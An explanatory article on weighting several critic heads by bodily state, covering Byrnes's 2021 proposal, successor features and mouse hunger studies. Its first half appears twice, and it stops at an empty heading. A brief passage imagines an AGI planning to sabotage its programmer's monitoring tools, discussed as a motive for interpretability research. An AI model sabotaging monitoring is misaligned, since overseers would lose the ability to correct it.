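# State-dependent weighting of critic heads and predicting behavior from their sum

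## Separate value predictions and their weighted sum

State-dependent weighting of critic heads computes how good an action is for an agent whose needs change. The agent learns several separate predictions, such as one about food, one about rest and one about pain. A fixed rule then multiplies each prediction by a weight that depends on the state of the body, and adds up the results. Hunger raises the weight on food and a full stomach lowers it, so a plan to eat can go from attractive to unattractive within minutes, even though the agent has learned nothing new about eating. Versions of the idea appear in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that studies learning from reward), in theories of how animals choose, and in proposals for brain-like AI, meaning AI that would learn and decide on the same principles as a brain. Part of the idea's appeal is that an observer could read the separate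 predictions and their weights, though it is less clear whether the observer could also predict what the agent will do next.

### Reward, value and the critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. Its policy is its learned tendency to produce particular actions or thoughts in a given situation. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from here on if it keeps following that policy. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. Walking to the kitchen brings a hungry person no reward in itself, but it has a high value because a meal usually follows.

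Most formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent pursues only the next reward when γ is 0 and becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

The critic is the part of the agent that holds the learned value function, and temporal-difference learning is a common way to train it. Suppose the critic's output for the present situation is 5. The agent takes a step, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation where the output is 6. With γ at 1, the step is evidence that the first output should have been 1 + 6 = 7, so the algorithm moves the 5 some way towards 7. The difference of 2 is the reward prediction error. The algorithm can therefore update each estimate from the reward and the next estimate, without waiting for the final outcome.

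### The weighted sum

An ordinary critic has one output. The design at issue here has several, and each of them is a critic head: a learned output that predicts one innate signal, or one component of reward, from the agent's current situation or thought. Write x for the thought or action under evaluation and b for the state of the body. Head number i gives the prediction Vᵢ(x), and wᵢ(b) is its weight, the number by which the system multiplies that prediction before adding. The weighted sum is then

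V(x, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ(b) Vᵢ(x)

In this formula, the thought affects only the heads' predictions, and the state of the body affects only the weights. This separates what the agent has learned about the world from what it needs at the moment. The separation is a simplification, since a food prediction might itself shift with hunger, but it makes the scheme easy to interpret.

Take an agent with two heads, food and rest, and two plans.

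| Plan | Food head | Rest head | Total when hungry (weights 1 and 0.5) | Total when full (weights −0.2 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Nap | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the agent is hungry, eating totals 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and the nap totals 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. When it is full, the food weight drops to −0.2, so eating totals −0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.3, while the nap stays at 1.5. The choice reverses although no head has changed. With the rest weight held at 0.5, eating totals 4w + 0.5 for a food weight of w, which equals the nap's 1.5 when w is 0.25. An observer who sees the food weight fall from 1 to 0.3 should therefore still expect the agent to eat, but should expect it to nap if the weight falls below 0.25.

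### Byrnes's proposal of 2021

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposed a design of this kind in January 2021 in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability, and raised two objections to the ordinary critic, which has a single output.

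One problem was that the critic's output doesn't show why a thought is attractive. Suppose a programmer finds that an AGI is thinking about its own thinking. The thought may be part of a plan to sabotage the programmer's monitoring tools, or a harmless way of working more efficiently. The critic's output is a high number in both cases. If the reward had many components that meant different things to the programmer, a record of which component had made the thought attractive would at least be a clue.

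His other complaint was about delay. Byrnes imagines an alien who deletes from someone's brain the reward for being admired by people they look up to. Making everybody laugh no longer feels rewarding, so the person soon stops telling jokes. But this person also watches football, a habit they picked up over the years to fit in with friends, without noticing why. That habit fades much later, because its value came from the deleted reward through a long series of indirect associations, and learning has to update them gradually. An AGI whose designers had just corrected its reward would likewise go on pursuing the old one for some time. Byrnes wanted an AGI's motives to change as promptly as a car's wheels respond to the steering wheel.

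His remedy leaves most of the system unchanged. The designer feeds the reward components into the learner separately instead of adding them up first, so reward becomes a list of numbers (a vector). Temporal-difference learning trains one value output for each component, using the same update as before. To compare two thoughts, the system adds the outputs, since a comparison requires a single number. The policy still learns from the total prediction error.

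As Byrnes says, the agent so far behaves just like an ordinary one. This is exact if the values are stored in a lookup table. In a neural network whose heads share layers, training one head slightly changes the others' outputs, so the match is probably only close. But the designer can now see which component a thought's value came from. She can also remove a component from the sum by setting its weight to zero, and every value calculation from then on runs as if that reward had never existed. Byrnes notes that the weights could take any values and that the rule need not be a sum. If it took the minimum of the outputs, for example, a plan would score well only if every component gave it a high value.

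He guessed that all this would add a few percent to the computation, since having twenty outputs instead of one barely enlarges a network. He thought that learning a separate policy for every component would take several times as much computation, so he left the policy as it was. As a result, the policy adjusts only gradually after the weights change, and the old ideas keep coming to mind for a while.

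### The earlier work on successor features

Byrnes described the post as brainstorming by someone still learning the field, and he asked whether he was reinventing something. To a fair extent he was, and commenters pointed him to several lines of existing research. One commenter singled out successor features as an answer to the problem of delay.

The work in question is by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose that the expected reward for a step is a weighted sum of measurable features of that step, r = φ · w, where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. For each feature the agent learns the discounted total it can expect in future under a given policy. These totals are the successor features, ψ, and the value of taking action a in situation s under that policy is

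Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

This is the weighted sum again, with ψ in place of the heads. If the weights change, multiplying ψ by the new weights gives the new value of the old policy, and nothing has to be relearned. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an animal for which food and water become more or less desirable as its hunger and thirst change, which can be modelled by letting w represent the agent's current tastes. They credit this approach to a 2005 paper by Natarajan and Tadepalli, so the link between needs and weights was at least fifteen years old when Byrnes wrote.

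They also tested the method on a simulated agent that moved through four rooms, picking up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards attached to the classes changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Agents with successor features earned on average more than twice the return of another method that also reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as standard learning from scratch. This is good evidence that separating predictions from weights helps when rewards keep changing. It is weaker evidence for Byrnes's design, because these agents stored a new set of predictions for each task and chose among the corresponding policies, while Byrnes's agent has one policy and one set of heads.

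Another commenter doubted that the delay was a general problem, arguing that an agent that plans with a model of the world can foresee that parties no longer lead to anything rewarding and change its behaviour at once. Byrnes did not fully agree, because "model-based" covers many different designs. In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, he writes that agents that plan far ahead generally still use a learned value function to decide whether a plan is good. That seems to me a better reply to the commenter, though the post does not present it as one.

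## Separate value predictions and their weighted sum

State-dependent weighting of critic heads computes how good an action is for an agent whose needs change. The agent learns several predictions, for instance one about food, one about rest and one about pain. A fixed rule then multiplies each prediction by a weight that depends on the state of the body, and adds up the results. Hunger raises the weight on food and a full stomach lowers it, so a plan to eat can become unattractive within minutes even though the agent has learned nothing new about eating. Versions of the idea appear in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that studies learning from reward), in theories of how animals choose, and in proposals for brain-like AI, meaning AI that would learn and decide on the same principles as a brain. Part of its appeal is that an observer could read the separate predictions and their weights,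 but it is less clear whether the observer could also predict what the agent will do next.

### Reward, value and the critic

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward that scores what just happened. Its policy is its learned tendency to produce particular actions or thoughts in a given situation. A value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps following that policy. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. For a hungry person, walking to the kitchen brings no reward in itself but has a high value because a meal usually follows.

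Most formulations discount later rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. Barto notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent pursues only the next reward when γ is 0 and becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1.

The critic is the part of the agent that holds the learned value function, and temporal-difference learning is a common way to train it. Suppose the critic outputs 5 for the current situation. The agent takes a step, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation for which the critic outputs 6. With γ at 1, the step is evidence that the first output should have been 1 + 6 = 7, so the algorithm moves the 5 part of the way towards 7. The gap of 2 is the reward prediction error. Because the algorithm updates each estimate using the next one, the agent can learn before it reaches the final outcome.

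### The weighted sum

An ordinary critic has one output. The design at issue here has several, and each of them is a critic head: a learned output that predicts one innate signal, or one component of reward, from the agent's current situation or thought. Write x for the thought or action under evaluation and b for the state of the body. Head number i gives the prediction Vᵢ(x), and wᵢ(b) is its weight, the number by which the system multiplies that prediction before adding. The weighted sum is then

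V(x, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ(b) Vᵢ(x)

In this formula, the thought affects only the heads' predictions, and the state of the body affects only their weights. This separates what the agent has learned about the world from what it currently needs, which makes the scheme easy to understand. It is a simplification, since a food prediction might itself shift with hunger.

Take an agent with two heads, food and rest, and two plans.

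| Plan | Food head | Rest head | Total when hungry (weights 1 and 0.5) | Total when full (weights −0.2 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Nap | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the agent is hungry, eating totals 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and the nap totals 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. When it is full, eating totals −0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.3 and the nap stays at 1.5. The agent's choice reverses although the heads' predictions have not changed. If the food weight is w and the rest weight stays at 0.5, eating totals 4w + 0.5, which equals the nap's 1.5 when w is 0.25. An observer who saw the food weight fall from 1 to 0.3 should therefore still expect the agent to eat, but should expect it to nap if the weight falls below 0.25.

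### Byrnes's proposal of 2021

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposed a design of this kind in January 2021 in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability, and he had two objections to the ordinary critic, which has a single output.

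One problem was that the critic's output doesn't show why a thought is attractive. Suppose a programmer finds that an AGI is thinking about its own thinking. The thought may be part of a plan to sabotage the programmer's monitoring tools, or a harmless way of working more efficiently. The critic outputs a high number in both cases. If the reward had many components that meant different things to the programmer, a record of which component made the thought attractive would at least be a clue.

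Byrnes's other complaint was that behavior can lag behind a change in reward. He imagines an alien who deletes from someone's brain the reward for being admired by people they look up to. The person stops telling jokes after a few evenings, because making everybody laugh no longer feels rewarding. But they also watch football, a habit they developed over the years to fit in with friends, without noticing the reason. That habit fades much later, because its value came from the deleted reward through many intermediate steps, and learning has to work back through them one by one. An AGI whose designers had just corrected its reward would likewise go on pursuing the old one for some time. Byrnes wanted an AGI's motives to change promptly, as a car's wheels turn when the driver turns the steering wheel.

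His remedy leaves most of the system unchanged. The designer feeds the reward components to the learner separately instead of adding them up beforehand, so the reward becomes a list of numbers (a vector). Temporal-difference learning trains one value output for each component, using the same update as before. To compare two thoughts, the system adds up the outputs for each thought, since a comparison requires a single number. The policy still learns from the total prediction error.

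Byrnes says that, up to this point, the agent behaves just like an ordinary one. This is exact if the values are stored in a lookup table, but probably only approximate in a neural network whose heads share layers, because training one head slightly disturbs the others. The designer, however, can now see which component a thought's value came from. She can also leave a component out of the sum by setting its weight to zero, and every value calculation from then on runs as if that reward had never existed. Byrnes notes that the weights could take any values and that the rule need not be a sum. If the rule took the minimum of the outputs, for example, a plan would score well only if every component favoured it.

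He guessed that this would add a few percent to the computation, since replacing one output with twenty barely enlarges a network. He thought that learning a separate policy for every component would multiply the computation several times, so he left the policy as it was. As a result, the policy adjusts only gradually after the weights change, and the old ideas keep coming to mind for a while.

### The earlier work on successor features

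Byrnes described the post as brainstorming by someone still learning the field and asked whether he was reinventing something. To a fair extent he was, and commenters pointed him to several lines of existing research. One commenter singled out successor features as an answer to the problem of delay.

The work in question is by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose that the expected reward for a step is a weighted sum of measurable features of that step, r = φ · w, where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. For each feature the agent learns the discounted total it can expect in future under a given policy. These totals are the successor features, ψ, and the value of taking action a in situation s under that policy is

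Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

This is the same weighted sum, with ψ in place of the heads. If the weights change, multiplying ψ by the new weights gives the old policy's new value without any relearning. Barreto and colleagues note that food and water become more or less desirable as hunger and thirst come and go, and that one can model this by letting w represent the agent's current tastes. They cite a 2005 paper by Natarajan and Tadepalli for this approach, so the link between needs and weights was well over a decade old when Byrnes wrote.

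They also tested the method on a simulated agent that moved through four rooms, picking up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Agents with successor features earned on average more than twice the return of another method that also reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as standard Q-learning. This is good evidence that separating predictions from weights helps when rewards keep changing. It is weaker evidence for Byrnes's design, which has one policy and one set of heads, because these agents stored a new set of predictions for each task and used the whole collection to choose actions.

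Another commenter doubted that the delay was a general problem. The commenter argued that an agent that plans with a model of the world can look ahead, find that social approval no longer leads to anything rewarding, and change its behaviour at once. Byrnes did not quite agree, because "model-based" covers many different designs. His later post *Reward Function Design* gives a more specific answer: agents that make complex, far-sighted plans generally still use a learned value function to judge whether a plan is good. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug that would rate as excellent under their innate reward, because taking it conflicts with their learned values. A stale critic is therefore still a problem for agents that plan this way, however well they plan.

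### His model of the brain

By August 2021 Byrnes had come to think the brain does more or less what he had proposed for machines. He has since developed the idea in a long series on brain-like AGI, which he revised again in 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his notes on an earlier revision, describes the brain as combining large learning systems, such as the cortex, with specific evolved reflexes in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He calls the largely hardwired part the Steering Subsystem. The model is a hypothesis, and he does not present it as neuroscientific consensus.

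A hungry person is sitting at a desk, and their Thought Generator settles on the idea of walking to the café for a sandwich. The Thought Generator is Byrnes's name for the learned system that proposes thoughts, plans and actions (roughly the cortex). A "thought" here includes what the person is seeing, remembering and intending, as well as what they are putting into words. Their surroundings and knowledge limit what they can think, but many thoughts remain possible, and the policy favours some over others.

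Learned predictors then score the thought. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors and suggests there are perhaps hundreds or thousands. Most of the kinds he lists make visceral predictions, which are short-range forecasts of a specific bodily signal, such as tasting something sweet, salivating, getting goosebumps, or releasing the stress hormone cortisol. One assessor instead makes an overall value guess, a single estimate of how good the thought is, not broken down by need. Together the scores form what he calls a scorecard, which translates the thought into signals the hypothalamus can use. Genes could not wire the concept of a café into the hypothalamus, but evolution could build a circuit that responds to a signal for "food is coming".

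That circuit belongs to the Steering Subsystem, which combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and the body's energy stores. A forecast of eating raises the thought's value if the person is hungry and lowers it if they have overeaten. The result is a single positive or negative signal. A strongly positive signal strengthens the thought, which can then control the muscles and prompt further thoughts about how to carry it out. A strongly negative signal makes the brain drop the thought, and the Thought Generator produces another.

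The predictors and the Thought Generator both learn continuously. If the scorecard predicted a meal and none came, the Steering Subsystem sends a correction, and the eating predictor scores similar thoughts lower next time. The Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts that get a positive signal.

This model differs from the table of meals and naps in two ways. First, options often come up one after another. Someone thinks of the gym, then of the café, and the second idea survives if it seems better than the first, so the brain may never have all the candidates and their totals available at once. Second, the heads differ from those of the 2021 proposal. They predict things like tasting food in the next moments, whereas a drive-specific value head predicts how much a drive such as hunger will contribute to total reward over the long run, directly or indirectly. Byrnes recommends that designers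 give an AGI a drive-specific value head for each of its drives. His brain model relies on visceral predictions together with the undivided overall guess, so the "more or less" in his claim that the brain already works this way is an important qualification.

### What the heads reveal

Byrnes says such heads offer "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of interpretability. He uses "interpretability" to mean being able to look into any part of a trained system and understand what it is doing and why. A person reading the heads can learn only the answers to a fixed list of questions, such as whether the present thought involves eating, or at least things that have gone together with eating in the past.

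Drive-specific value heads may still be very useful, because they can show an observer which innate drive a thought serves even if the observer doesn't understand the thought at all. For example, an AGI might favour some trick for organising its thoughts because the trick has helped with brainstorming, which has helped with proving theorems, which has helped with debugging code, and so on through ten more links to an innate drive. Interpreting the thoughts themselves would be difficult because of the size of the system. In his notes on the revised series, Byrnes warns that a brain-like AGI's model of the world could have millions of unlabelled entries and would keep changing as it ran. There are only a few value heads, and each can be labelled by the signal that trains it.

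But if curiosity is behind both the possible sabotage and the harmless alternative, the curiosity head will be high for both, and the observer can tell them apart only if the designer included another head on which they differ. Even then, the reading depends on whether that head has learned the right thing. A head trained on familiar situations can be wrong about a plan unlike any the agent has tried, and an observer would most want to check new plans.

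The sum therefore has to be judged separately as an explanation of why a thought is attractive, as a predictor of which of two given options wins, and as a predictor of what the agent will actually do. In the hungry agent, food supplied 4 of the 4.5 points for eating. This explains the attraction of eating at the level of the heads' categories, provided that the agent really does evaluate thoughts by this sum. An observer who knows that the agent is comparing a meal with a nap can predict the winner by computing both totals. The origin of the numbers hardly matters for this prediction, as long as they are accurate at the moment of choice. To predict that the agent will actually eat, the observer would also have to know that a meal will come to mind, that nothing with a higher total will come to mind after it, and that the agent will act on the comparison rather than out of habit.

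## How hunger and other needs set the weights

The example of the meal and the nap used arbitrary food weights of 1 when the agent was hungry and −0.2 when it was full. A working agent needs a rule that converts a measure of its bodily state, such as how far its energy stores have fallen, into a weight. The choice of rule affects predictions, because two rules can give the same weight when the agent is slightly hungry but different weights when it is starving.

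### Scaling a learned value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed one of the simplest rules. Incentive salience is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on an animal. The authors also call it "wanting", to distinguish it from how much the animal enjoys the reward once it arrives. If a tone has often come before sugar water, the tone has a learned value for the rat. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a physiological factor, κ (kappa), adjusts this value each time the rat hears the tone. In the multiplicative form of the model,

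wanting = κ × r

where r is the learned reward value. κ is always positive. It is 1 if the animal is in the same state as during learning, more than 1 if its appetite has grown, and less than 1 if it has eaten its fill. A cue with a learned value of 1.3 would have a pull of 5.2 at κ = 4 and 0.13 at κ = 0.1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt mainly affects cues for salt, though Zhang and colleagues allow for some spillover between appetites.

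κ is close to a weight on a critic head, but in Zhang and colleagues' full formula it multiplies only the immediate reward. The formula then adds the discounted value of everything later without scaling it. Suppose a rat hears two tones in a row and then gets sugar. An increase in κ should mostly affect the value of the second tone, which comes right before the sugar. Zhang and colleagues report that recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region they regard as a final common path for such signals, fit this prediction. However, they produced the increase with amphetamine, and hunger may not act the same way.

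The multiplicative form fails for salt. Rats find very salty water disgusting, but when their bodies run short of salt for the first time, a cue for that water becomes attractive before they have tasted it again. Multiplying the cue's negative learned value by a positive κ can't make it positive. If the learned value is −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the product is −6.5, so a rat that badly needs salt should find the cue even more repulsive.

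Letting κ go negative would change the sign, but it would also reverse the rat's preferences among salty drinks. Three solutions with values of −1, −2 and −3 would become 1, 2 and 3, and the most disgusting would now be the best. Zhang and colleagues say that real animals often keep their order of preference when a whole group of tastes changes from bad to good. For such cases they use an additive form,

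wanting = r + log κ

With a natural logarithm, a κ of 5 adds about 1.6 to every solution, so −1.3 becomes +0.3 and the order doesn't change.

The model therefore has two formulas, and anyone using it to predict behaviour has to know in advance whether a value is about to cross zero. The additive form also gives a cue the same boost however much salt it predicts. Van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, cite dopamine recordings that count against the additive form. Animals that had met the salt cue only when they weren't short of salt later showed almost no dopamine response to it, whether or not they were short of salt at the time. But the additive form gives the cue a higher value when the animal is short of salt, even if the animal has learned nothing about the cue. The objection is fair as long as the dopamine response to a cue reflects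 its value, which van Swieten and Bogacz assume.

### Several attributes, each with its own need

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, get rid of the second formula. They suppose that a drink has more than one attribute and that the cue makes the rat recall them. Very salty water, for example, supplies salt but also threatens to raise the concentration of salt in the blood to a harmful level. The model multiplies each attribute by its corresponding need and adds the results to get the value of the drink.

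In their example, a moderate solution has a salt value of 0.5 and a danger value of 0, while a strong solution has a salt value of 1 and a danger value of −1. The weight on danger stays at 2. The moderate solution is therefore worth half the salt weight, and the strong one is worth the salt weight minus 2. The first three rows below come from their example, and the last extends the same arithmetic.

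| Weight on salt | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Between the second and third rows, the strong solution changes from repulsive to attractive, while the moderate one remains better. Zhang and colleagues needed a logarithm to produce this pattern.

The weight of −1 in the first row breaks Smith and Read's rule that κ is positive, but they have another version that doesn't need negative weights. It subtracts a separate aversive term from an appetitive term, which represents what draws the rat towards the drink. The moderate solution now scores 1 for appeal and 0.1 for danger, and the strong one scores 2 and 1. The danger scores are multiplied by 4, the product of a need of 2 and a factor of 2 for loss aversion (the tendency for losses to count for more than equal gains). The moderate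 and strong solutions are worth −0.3 and −3.8 when the salt weight is 0.1, and 2.6 and 2 when it is 3. The totals change sign because the salt weight has grown, and both weights stay positive throughout.

The last row of the table shows a weakness that Smith and Read acknowledge. Once the salt weight passes 4, the strong solution becomes the favourite, a reversal that the experiments do not show. They argue that a living rat's need for salt probably never gets that high. They may be right, but the problem comes from multiplying and adding and has little to do with their particular numbers. If one option contains more of the needed thing than another, its total rises faster as the weight rises, and it must eventually win unless the weight has a ceiling. Smith and Read did not measure the ceiling, and they chose the numbers by hand. They show that a weighted sum can reproduce the rats' preferences,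 but not that rats compute one.

They also turn the totals into probabilities with softmax, a standard formula whose "temperature" sets how random the choice is. With totals of 1.5 and 1, the rat picks the moderate solution about 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 99% of the time at 0.1. An observer who knew both totals exactly would still need to know the temperature to say how reliable a prediction was.

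### Deriving the weight from a set point

So far the weights have been chosen to fit the example. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from homeostasis, the regulation of things like temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each regulated quantity has an ideal level, called its set point. The animal's drive measures how far its body is from all the set points together, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive.

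With a single need, a simple choice is to let the drive be the square of the deficit. If the deficit is d and a meal has size k, the deficit after the meal is d − k, so

reward = d² − (d − k)² = 2dk − k²

The term 2dk is the meal size, k, times a weight of twice the deficit, 2d. Using the weight alone omits the remaining term, −k².

| Deficit | Meal size | Drive before | Drive after | Reward | Weight × meal size |
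|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 81 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 | −12 | 24 |

The weight predicts the value of small meals well. A meal of size 1 is worth much more at a deficit of 10 than at a deficit of 2, and its value is slightly negative at the set point. But the last meal, of size 6, takes the animal from 2 below the set point to 4 above it. An observer who multiplied the meal's size by the current weight would get +24 and expect the animal to eat, although the meal would leave it worse off.

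The error shrinks if the animal eats in small bites and the weight on food falls as it eats. At a deficit of 2, a bite of size 0.1 is worth 0.39, and the estimate from the weight is 0.4. The animal would stop eating when the deficit reached zero. The error becomes a problem when the animal has to commit to a large amount in advance.

Another remedy is to add a head, so that one head predicts the size of the meal, k, and another predicts k². The reward, 2dk − k², is then exactly a weighted sum of the two predictions, with a weight of 2d on the first and a constant weight of −1 on the second. Van Swieten and Bogacz use half this expression and propose that two populations of neurons in the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting actions, learn the two parts. These parts resemble Smith and Read's appetitive and aversive terms, and they explain why a drink can be good or bad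 depending on need, since its benefit grows with the deficit while its penalty stays the same.

The second head must predict the average of the square, which differs from the square of the average. Suppose a feeding place gives either nothing or a meal of size 2, with equal probability. The average meal is 1, but the average square is 2. At a deficit of 2, the gamble is worth 4 − 2 = 2, while a guaranteed meal of 1 is worth 4 − 1 = 3. The animal should therefore prefer the guaranteed meal, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent does learn to prefer a steady food supply to a variable one with the same average.

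They justify their definition of reward by proving that an agent that maximises the discounted sum of these rewards also minimises the discounted sum of its distances from the set point. The proof requires the discount factor γ to be below 1. Without discounting, a later fall in drive cancels any earlier rise, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and finishes, and an agent that nearly starved along the way would score as well as one that ate regularly.

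In animals the prediction and the weight seem to depend on different information. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. A new key then delivered water to the mouths of one group and, through a tube, to the stomachs of another. Only the animals that could taste the water switched to the new key. In further tests, however, the animals needed the same amount of water to satisfy them by either route. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates the benefit of a drink from its taste, while the need falls with the water that reaches the body. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it will reduce hunger but doesn't.

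### When thirst changes the weight on food

With more than one need, the result depends on how the distance function combines them. If the drive is the hunger deficit squared plus the thirst deficit squared, a meal reduces only the hunger part, and its value is the same however thirsty the animal is. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general function. It raises each deficit to the power n, adds the results, and takes the m-th root, where n is greater than m and m is greater than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a hunger deficit f and a thirst deficit t is

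drive = √(f⁴ + t⁴)

For an animal that isn't thirsty, this is just f², as before, so a meal of size 1 at a hunger deficit of 2 is still worth 3. If the animal also has a thirst deficit of 3, the drive is 9.85 before the meal and 9.06 after it, so the same meal is worth only 0.79. Thirst lowers the weight on food from 4 to about 1.6, although the animal is equally hungry in both cases.

Keramati and Gutkin chose this feature deliberately, because there is much evidence that needs suppress one another. For example, a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

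The interaction between hunger and thirst affects only some choices. The weight on food is 2f³ divided by the drive, and the weight on water is 2t³ divided by the same drive. Extra thirst raises the weight on water by increasing t³, but it lowers the weight on food only by increasing the drive, which divides both weights equally. The interaction therefore doesn't affect whether a small amount of food beats a small amount of water. It does matter when the alternative is outside the distance function. Suppose getting to the food takes 2 units of effort, which the agent subtracts from the total. The meal comes to 1 for an animal that is only hungry, so that animal goes and eats. It comes to −1.21 for one that is also thirsty, which stays where it is even if no water is available.

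A weighted sum can still describe all this if its weights depend on the whole state of the body. The weight on food would then depend on thirst too, and perhaps on every other need.

### The neurons that report hunger

Much of the research on how hunger influences choice in mammals concerns AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus named after a protein they make, agouti-related peptide. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* explains that hormones such as leptin and ghrelin signal the state of the body's energy stores to these neurons, and that going without food makes the neurons much more active. Stimulating them makes an animal search for food and eat intensely, while inhibiting them stops it from eating.

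The influence of these neurons on eating must somehow outlast their activity. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* reports that the activity drops rapidly when a mouse meets a cue for food, before the food can have restored its energy stores. If the weight on food were the activity at each moment, a hungry mouse would lose interest in food on noticing it. An experiment described below also supports a lasting influence, since mice ate more after stimulation that had ended before the food arrived.

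In the same work, mice avoided having their AgRP neurons activated and came to prefer flavours and places associated with inhibiting them. That fits the idea that reward is a fall in drive, since activating the neurons would suddenly raise it. But the title of the other paper calls the neurons' signal positive reinforcement, so researchers evidently disagree about how these neurons motivate feeding.

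### Food against company and safety

In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) gave male mice a choice between food and a sexually receptive female. Each mouse went through five conditions: fed, deprived of food for 18 hours, deprived of food for 48 hours, fed but with its AgRP neurons stimulated during the trial, and fed with the neurons stimulated for 20 minutes beforehand. Trials lasted 20 minutes, with 16 mice per group. The researchers classified each mouse's behaviour second by second.

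With both food and a female in the cage, hungrier males ate more and spent less time mating. They mated least when the researchers stimulated the neurons during the trial. The female's presence also reduced eating at every level of hunger. But when there was no food, the males spent about as much time mating however hungry they were.

A plain weighted sum predicts this. Hunger raises the total for eating above the total for mating, but if there is nothing to eat, males mate as usual. If hunger also lowered the value of mating directly, as in Keramati and Gutkin's function, one might expect hungry males to mate less even without food. The result is evidence against a strong interaction but doesn't rule out a weaker one, since mating may have been the best option even at a reduced value.

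In their own cages, the females ate more in all four hunger conditions than when fed, including the one in which stimulation had already ended. They ate less in a male's empty cage, and even less with the male in it. Fasting for 48 hours made them less receptive to the male, but stimulating their AgRP neurons did not. A long fast changes much else in the body, including glucose, insulin and stress hormone levels, so AgRP activity alone is an incomplete measure of hunger.

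In an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Hunger-driven motivational state competition* (2016), Burnett, Li and colleagues set hunger against other needs. According to a summary in Neuroscience News, *Hunger May Be More Motivating Than Thirst, Anxiety or Fear* (2016), stimulating AgRP neurons biased mice towards consuming calories and competed with other innate drives. It also reduced anxious behaviour, depending on where the food was.

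Jikomes and colleagues trained mice to respond to one visual cue for food and to escape onto a platform when another cue warned of a shock. Hungry mice worked for the food and largely failed to avoid the shocks, while mice that had been fed again did the reverse. Stimulating AgRP neurons made fed mice work for food if the stimulation began in their home cage, but not if it began after they had entered the dangerous arena. In both cases the mice were in the same arena with the same neurons active, so weights that depend only on present need and present danger can't explain the difference. The order in which the two motives arose seems to matter, so the state b in w(b) would have to include some recent history.

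Hunger can also change how an animal responds to danger. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* (2019) reports that mice were less anxious after 24 hours without food than after 12 hours or when fed. Activating AgRP neurons reduced anxiety in fed mice, and inhibiting them weakened the effect of fasting. In the weighted sum, hunger appears to lower the weight on danger as well as raise the weight on food. Given the difference between 12 and 24 hours, these weights may not change in proportion to the time since the last meal.

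Recent studies have begun to identify circuits through which danger and hunger oppose each other. *Corticotropin-releasing factor neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* (2026) describes neurons that respond to many kinds of stress and become less active as a mouse starts eating in a frightening place. Activating them makes mice eat less and avoid more. *A lateral hypothalamic neuronal population expressing leptin receptors counteracts anxiety* (2025) describes neurons that help hungry mice eat in the middle of a brightly lit, unfamiliar arena. Stimulating the input from the prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus inhibited these neurons in anxious mice but not in calm ones, and the difference persisted under food restriction. Two equally hungry mice may therefore give danger quite different weights.

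Hunger also affects behaviour that isn't obviously related to food. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) found that hunger can make some female mice aggressive towards pups, depending on their hormonal state. Contact with pups raises AgRP activity, while food cues lower it, so the mice don't seem to regard the pups as food. This effect would be hard to predict from a weight on food alone.

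### Measuring the weights

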